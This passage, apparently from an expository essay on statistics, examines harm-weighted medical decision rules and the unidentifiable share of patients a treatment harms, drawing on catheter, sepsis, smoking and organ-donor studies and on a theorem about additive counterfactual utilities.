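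Similarly, when the data leave a range for H, the lower limit is 0 in any group where the drug raises survival. If H is 0, the rule recommends the drug at any weight. Trials and surveys like these therefore cannot prove that a doctor who follows the rule should withhold a drug that raises survival in the patient's group. To reach that conclusion, the doctor must add an assumption about H, such as statistical independence, or adopt a method for deciding without knowing H.

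Mueller and Pearl could accept all of this and still say that a man may refuse the drug because he fears it will kill him. Sarvet and Stensrud allow that patients are free to hold such views, so they object mainly to basing public policy on them. But Mueller and Pearl do not explain why a man who knows nothing about his own type should accept a 21% chance of survival by refusing when he could have 49% with the drug. Showing that the drug kills some men does not explain this, since the 49% already accounts for those deaths.

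The comparison with imaginary numbers does not fill this gap. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that Descartes coined the term as an insult, and that mathematicians have often found ways to do without such numbers. François Viète, for example, used trigonometry to solve cubic equations in the sixteenth century. A more basic weakness of the comparison is that the harm-weighted rule makes the counterfactual share part of what the doctor is trying to achieve, so it remains in the final decision. A calculation with imaginary numbers can end in a real number that people can check in other ways, and counterfactuals can help in the same way when researchers use them to derive limits from survival rates.

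Interventionists have more difficulty with questions about the past. Tian and Pearl defended counterfactuals partly by appealing to how people argue in modern law and medicine. Sarvet and Stensrud acknowledge that American malpractice law seems to rely on counterfactuals, since it asks whether a patient would have avoided a bad outcome "but for" the doctor's actions. But they argue that, on one reading of the law, a doctor is liable only if the patient was certain to live without the treatment and certain to die with it, which survival rates are enough to establish.

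A court with a less demanding standard would need more information. If all men take the drug, 21 of every 51 who die, or about 41%, would have lived without it. The trial alone shows only that this share is between 0 and 41%. Among the men who die, the share is 21 in 30, or 70%, for those who would have avoided the drug and 0 for those who would have chosen it. A family asking whether the drug killed a man who died needs one of these figures, even though no treatment decision now depends on it.

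## Heart catheters and a small trial: what the rule recommends on patient data

A doctor who gives harm extra weight usually has to act without knowing H. Ben-Michael and colleagues developed a method for making such decisions and tried it on right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic test in which doctors pass a thin tube into the artery from the heart to the lungs. The test can lead doctors to a treatment that saves the patient, but a 1996 study by Connors and colleagues found that the test raised deaths on average.

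The data come from that study, which covered 5,735 intensive care patients, 2,184 of whom had a catheter. Patients count as survivors if they were alive after 30 days. Doctors chose who got a catheter, so Ben-Michael and colleagues have to assume that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the choice was unrelated to how each patient would have fared. On that assumption, they estimate that catheters raise 30-day mortality by 4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2. If doctors tended to pick patients who were sicker in ways the records miss, this estimate is too high.

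The analysis treats no catheter as the status quo. A patient whom the catheter saves scores +1, and a patient whom it kills scores between −0.5 and −2, so the weight w ranges from 0.5 to 2. A weight below 1 describes a doctor who would rather cause a death than fail to prevent one.

### Three versions of the worst case

Within a group of similar patients, the two survival rates limit H to a range. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider every value in the range and pick the decision with the smallest worst-case loss. They measure the loss against three policies, and which one they compare against can change the decision.

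In the two-revolver example with w = 2, the score for switching to the seven-chamber gun lies between −5/84 and 1/84, depending on H.

- **Compared with always staying**, a player who switches could lose 5/84 and a player who stays loses nothing, so the player stays.
- **Compared with always switching**, a player who stays could lose 1/84 and a player who switches loses nothing, so the player switches.
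- **Compared with someone who knows H and decides correctly**, a player could lose 5/84 by switching and 1/84 by staying, so the player stays. Statisticians call this criterion minimax regret.

| Policy used for comparison | Gain in survival needed to switch | Fewest chambers accepted at w = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Always stay | More than (w − 1) × the largest possible H | 13 |
| Decide with knowledge of H | More than half of that | 10 |
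| Always switch | Any gain | 7 |

The three players have the same harm weight and evidence, and each plans for the worst case. But the player who compares with always switching maximises survival, as if w were 1. So a doctor who wants to be cautious about H still has to decide what counts as a loss.

All of these decisions can be made without knowing the true value of H. When the two survival rates add up to more than 100%, as they do for the guns, a player who uses always staying as the baseline switches only if doing so cuts the risk of death by a factor of more than w. When they add up to less than 100%, the player switches only if the chance of survival rises by a factor of more than w. The doctor's concern about each patient's potential outcomes therefore leads to a stricter test of the survival rates.

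### Which patients would get a catheter

For weights above 1, Ben-Michael and colleagues compare each policy with never using catheters, and separately with a doctor who knows H. Their simplest policies use only a patient's predicted chance of surviving two months and whether the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order. Patients get a catheter if their predicted chance is below a cut-off, which can differ between those with an order and those without.

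At w = 1, patients without an order get a catheter if their predicted chance is below 50%, and patients with an order never get one. The cut-off falls as w rises. If the baseline is never using catheters, nobody gets one once w is high enough. Under minimax regret, which is less strict, some patients with a low predicted chance still get a catheter at w = 2.

The estimated effect of a catheter is favourable for patients without an order whose predicted chance is above 80%, but unfavourable for patients in the middle. With a single cut-off, the policy cannot give catheters to the first group without also giving them to the second.

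Ben-Michael and colleagues then use decision trees, which sort each patient using up to three yes-or-no questions about ten clinical measurements. For each policy, they estimate the largest share of all patients it could harm and the largest share it could fail to save.

| Policy | Catheter could kill at most | Policy could fail to save at most |
|---|---|---|
| Almost nobody gets a catheter | About 0% | 25% |
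| Policy at w = 1 | 6% | Just over 18% |
| Almost everybody gets a catheter | 30% | About 0% |

They also report the effect on expected survival, but only as a plot of expected mortality in an appendix, with no numbers in the text. Mortality is highest when most patients get a catheter, falls to its lowest near w = 1, and rises again when doctors rarely use catheters.

The table gives a rough estimate of that rise. B − H equals the gain in survival even when B and H are both at their upper limits. The policy at w = 1 lowers the share of patients that doctors could fail to save from 25% to about 18%, so its catheters save at most about 7% of all patients. They kill at most 6%, which leaves a gain of about one percentage point. A doctor whose harm weight rules out every catheter would therefore lose about one more patient in 100 than one using w = 1. For a policy of giving everybody a catheter,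 the same subtraction gives 25 − 30 = −5 points, close to the separate estimate of −4.5.

So a high harm weight leads to few extra deaths here, while a weight far below 1 leads to more, because the rule then recommends a procedure that is harmful on average for more patients. This is an easy case for the rule, since a doctor who maximises survival would also withhold catheters from most patients.

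A hospital could avoid choosing w by limiting the share of patients it may harm and, within that limit, minimizing the number it fails to save. Ben-Michael and colleagues show that this is closely related to choosing a weight. A limit of 6% is easier to explain to patients than a weight, but the hospital could check only the largest possible share harmed, because the true share is unknown.

### A sepsis trial with 28 patients

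In *Starting Small*, Christy and Kowalski reanalyse a 2016 trial in which high-dose vitamin C seemed to save many lives. The trial had 28 patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, nine of the 14 patients in the control group died (36% survival), compared with two of the 14 who got vitamin C (86% survival).

Given these rates, vitamin C could have killed between zero and four of the 28 patients. Christy and Kowalski try to learn more from the likelihood, the probability that random assignment would have produced the observed result if the trial contained a given number of each kind of person.

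Christy and Kowalski explain the method in *Counting Defiers* with six smokers. A doctor picks three at random and offers to pay them if they quit. Two of those three quit, and so does one of the other three. If the same rates hold for all six, four would quit with the offer and two without it. In that case, the offer could deter none, one or both of the people who would quit without it.

| Put off by the offer | Persuaded by it | Quit either way | Smoke either way | Assignments that give the observed result |
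|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 of 20 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6 of 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 12 of 20 |

In the last row, the result occurs if the doctor picks two of the four people whom the offer persuades and one of the two whom it puts off. There are 6 × 2 = 12 ways to do that, so this row has the highest likelihood. The likelihood is generally higher when people fall into fewer kinds and each kind divides evenly between the two groups. This follows from counting alone, without any information about smoking or how people respond to payment.

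For the sepsis trial, the most likely division of patients is that vitamin C would save 21 and kill seven. Random assignment would then produce the observed result a little over 15% of the time, compared with 12.9% if vitamin C would save 14 and kill nobody. The trial therefore hardly distinguishes between a treatment that kills a quarter of patients and one that kills none.

Seven deaths exceed the limit of four because the observed survival rates are only estimates. If vitamin C saved 21 of the 28 patients and killed seven, the true survival rates among them would be 25% without it and 75% with it, and the observed rates in both groups would have been higher by chance.

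Christy and Kowalski set the weight w to 2 and try four decision rules, all of which recommend vitamin C. At higher weights, doctors would choose differently depending on how they estimate harm.

| Basis for the estimate | Saved | Killed | Give vitamin C if w is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody harmed | 14 | 0 | Any weight |
| Average over all possible divisions | 15.0 | 2.5 | 6 |
| Most harm that the observed rates allow | 18 | 4 | 4.5 |
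| Likeliest division | 21 | 7 | 3 |

The average starts with equal probability for all 4,495 ways of dividing 28 patients among the four kinds, then adjusts those probabilities for the trial's result. At w = 4, a doctor who relies on the most likely division would withhold vitamin C after a trial in which deaths fell from nine to two. A doctor using any of the other three estimates would give it.

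Ten larger trials later produced mixed results, and Christy and Kowalski suggest this may be because vitamin C harms some patients. That is possible, but their most likely division of patients implies the same 50-point gain as the division with no harm. Harm would explain smaller gains only if the later trials included a larger proportion of patients whom vitamin C harms. A small trial can also exaggerate a benefit by chance, which would explain the pattern without any harm.

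Christy and Kowalski also compare the four rules by their worst expected score in trials of two to 50 people. Their likelihood rule often does better than one based on the range of H, but a doctor who ignored the trial and tossed a coin would do better than all four. Their utility gives treating and not treating equal and opposite scores, so a coin toss always averages zero, while a rule that uses data can average less than zero because the data can be misleading. They regard the coin toss's advantage as a flaw in judging rules by the worst case, and it is also a reason not to rely on that standard when H is unknown.

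### Smokers and organ donors

In its main text, the June 2026 version of *Counting Defiers* replaces the sepsis trial with two other experiments. One offered pregnant smokers payments to quit. Of the 306 women who got the offer, 69 quit, compared with 26 of the 306 who did not get it. The most likely number of women whom the offer deterred from quitting is zero, but the 95% credible set, which contains the most probable divisions of the women by how they would respond, runs from 0 to 71 out of 612.

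The other experiment asked 115 people online whether they would become organ donors. When donation was the default and people had to opt out, 50 of 61 agreed. When they had to opt in, 23 of 54 did. In the most likely division, the opt-out default would persuade 66 people and put off 21, with a credible range of 0 to 34 put off. That division produces the observed result in 3.4% of random assignments. If the default put nobody off, the same result would occur in 3.1%.

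The estimates can also jump. Christy and Kowalski calculate that if 36% of the women had quit without payment instead of 8%, and the offer had still raised the rate by 14 points, the offer would most likely have put 36% of them off quitting, instead of none, and persuaded about 50%. A doctor with w = 2 who relied on the likeliest division would refuse to make the offer in that case but make it in the real one, although the average benefit is the same in both.

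The 2026 paper is also more explicit about how little the method can establish. It explains that the evidence on harm is weak and concerns only the people in the experiment. As the population they come from grows, the evidence about that population weakens, and in an infinite population only the usual range for H remains. This is a serious limitation for medicine, where the main purpose of a trial is to guide the treatment of later patients.

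In *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population* (2025), Chen, Roth and Spiess ask how far an analyst can use the same likelihood to test whether anyone was harmed, or to revise a belief about it. They show that with some prior beliefs, no trial result changes the probability that nobody was harmed. Christy and Kowalski reply that such priors rule out many divisions in advance and are extremely rare among all possible priors. Their reply is a good reason to think that an analyst can learn something about harm from a trial, but it does not make the evidence any stronger.

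### Why survival rates are not enough

In *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, Koch and Imai (2026) identify exactly which counterfactual utilities avoid this difficulty. They make the usual assumptions that treatment is as good as random among patients with the same recorded characteristics and that every patient has some chance of each treatment. The data then determine the difference in expected utility between any two policies if and only if the utility is additive. An additive utility is a sum of terms that each depend on the option taken and on only one potential outcome. It may also include a term that doesn't depend on the option taken, because that term cancels out of every comparison.

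The harm-weighted rule fails this test. Let y0 be 1 if a player would live with the six-chamber gun and 0 if not, and let y1 be the same for the seven-chamber gun. The score for switching at w = 2 is then:

0.5 × y1 − y0 + 0.5 × y0 × y1

This gives 0.5 to a player the switch saves, −1 to a player it kills and 0 to everyone else. The first two terms each depend on one gun, so their averages follow from the survival rates of 6/7 and 5/6. The last term depends on both guns, and its average is half the share of players who would survive whichever gun was used.

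That share could be anything from 29/42 to 35/42. If the guns are independent, it is 30/42, and the score is 3/7 − 5/6 + 15/42 = −1/21, as Gelman and Mikhaeil found. If it is 35/42, the score is 1/84 and the player switches. For a general weight w, with a life saved scored as 1, the last term is (w − 1) × y0 × y1, which is zero only when w = 1.

Koch and Imai also explain why an additive utility for two options always leads to the same choices as some standard utility. The decision compares only those two options, so a term about the outcome of the option not taken can be moved into that option's score. The judge's penalty for needless bail worked this way, so it required only the two rearrest rates.

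With two options, survival rates alone are not enough to estimate the preference behind the roulette result. To defend a harm-weighted decision, a hospital must therefore justify its assumption about H as well as cite trial results. Another hospital with the same weight and the same trial could make a different assumption and choose the other treatment. The theorem does not prove that a harm weight is unreasonable, since people can care about things that nobody can measure.

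### Three options

A third option can remove this equivalence. Koch and Imai describe a judge who can release an arrestee, impose supervision such as electronic monitoring, or order detention, which prevents all crime. In their example, 60% of arrestees commit a crime if released and 55% if supervised. Each crime counts as a loss of 1, each use of supervision as 0.03 and each use of detention as 0.3. The average loss is 0.60 for release, 0.58 for supervision and 0.30 for detention, so a judge with this standard utility detains everyone.

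Suppose the judge also regrets being needlessly harsh. Detention then carries an extra loss of 0.4 for each milder option that would have prevented a crime by that person, and supervision carries an extra loss of 0.04 if release would have been enough. The average loss from detention rises to 0.30 + 0.4 × (0.40 + 0.45) = 0.64 and that from supervision to 0.596, so the judge now chooses supervision. The calculation requires only the crime rate under each option.

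In another city, everybody would commit a crime if released, but the crime rates under supervision and detention are the same as before. The loss is now 0.58 for supervision and 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.48 for detention, so the judge chooses detention. A standard utility would have to rank supervision and detention the same way in both cities, because neither option has changed.

However, this extra freedom does not extend to the harm weight. Koch and Imai also consider adding a penalty when supervision leads to a crime that the person would not have committed if released. The average penalty depends on the joint distribution of the same person's two potential outcomes, so the crime rates are again not enough to determine it.

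The difficulty disappears if the options can be ordered so that moving from one to the next never harms anybody. Koch and Imai prove that every counterfactual utility is then additive, provided there are only two possible outcomes. With two treatments, researchers could therefore estimate the harm-weighted score if they knew that the new treatment harmed nobody. But H would then be 0, and the harm weight would make no difference.
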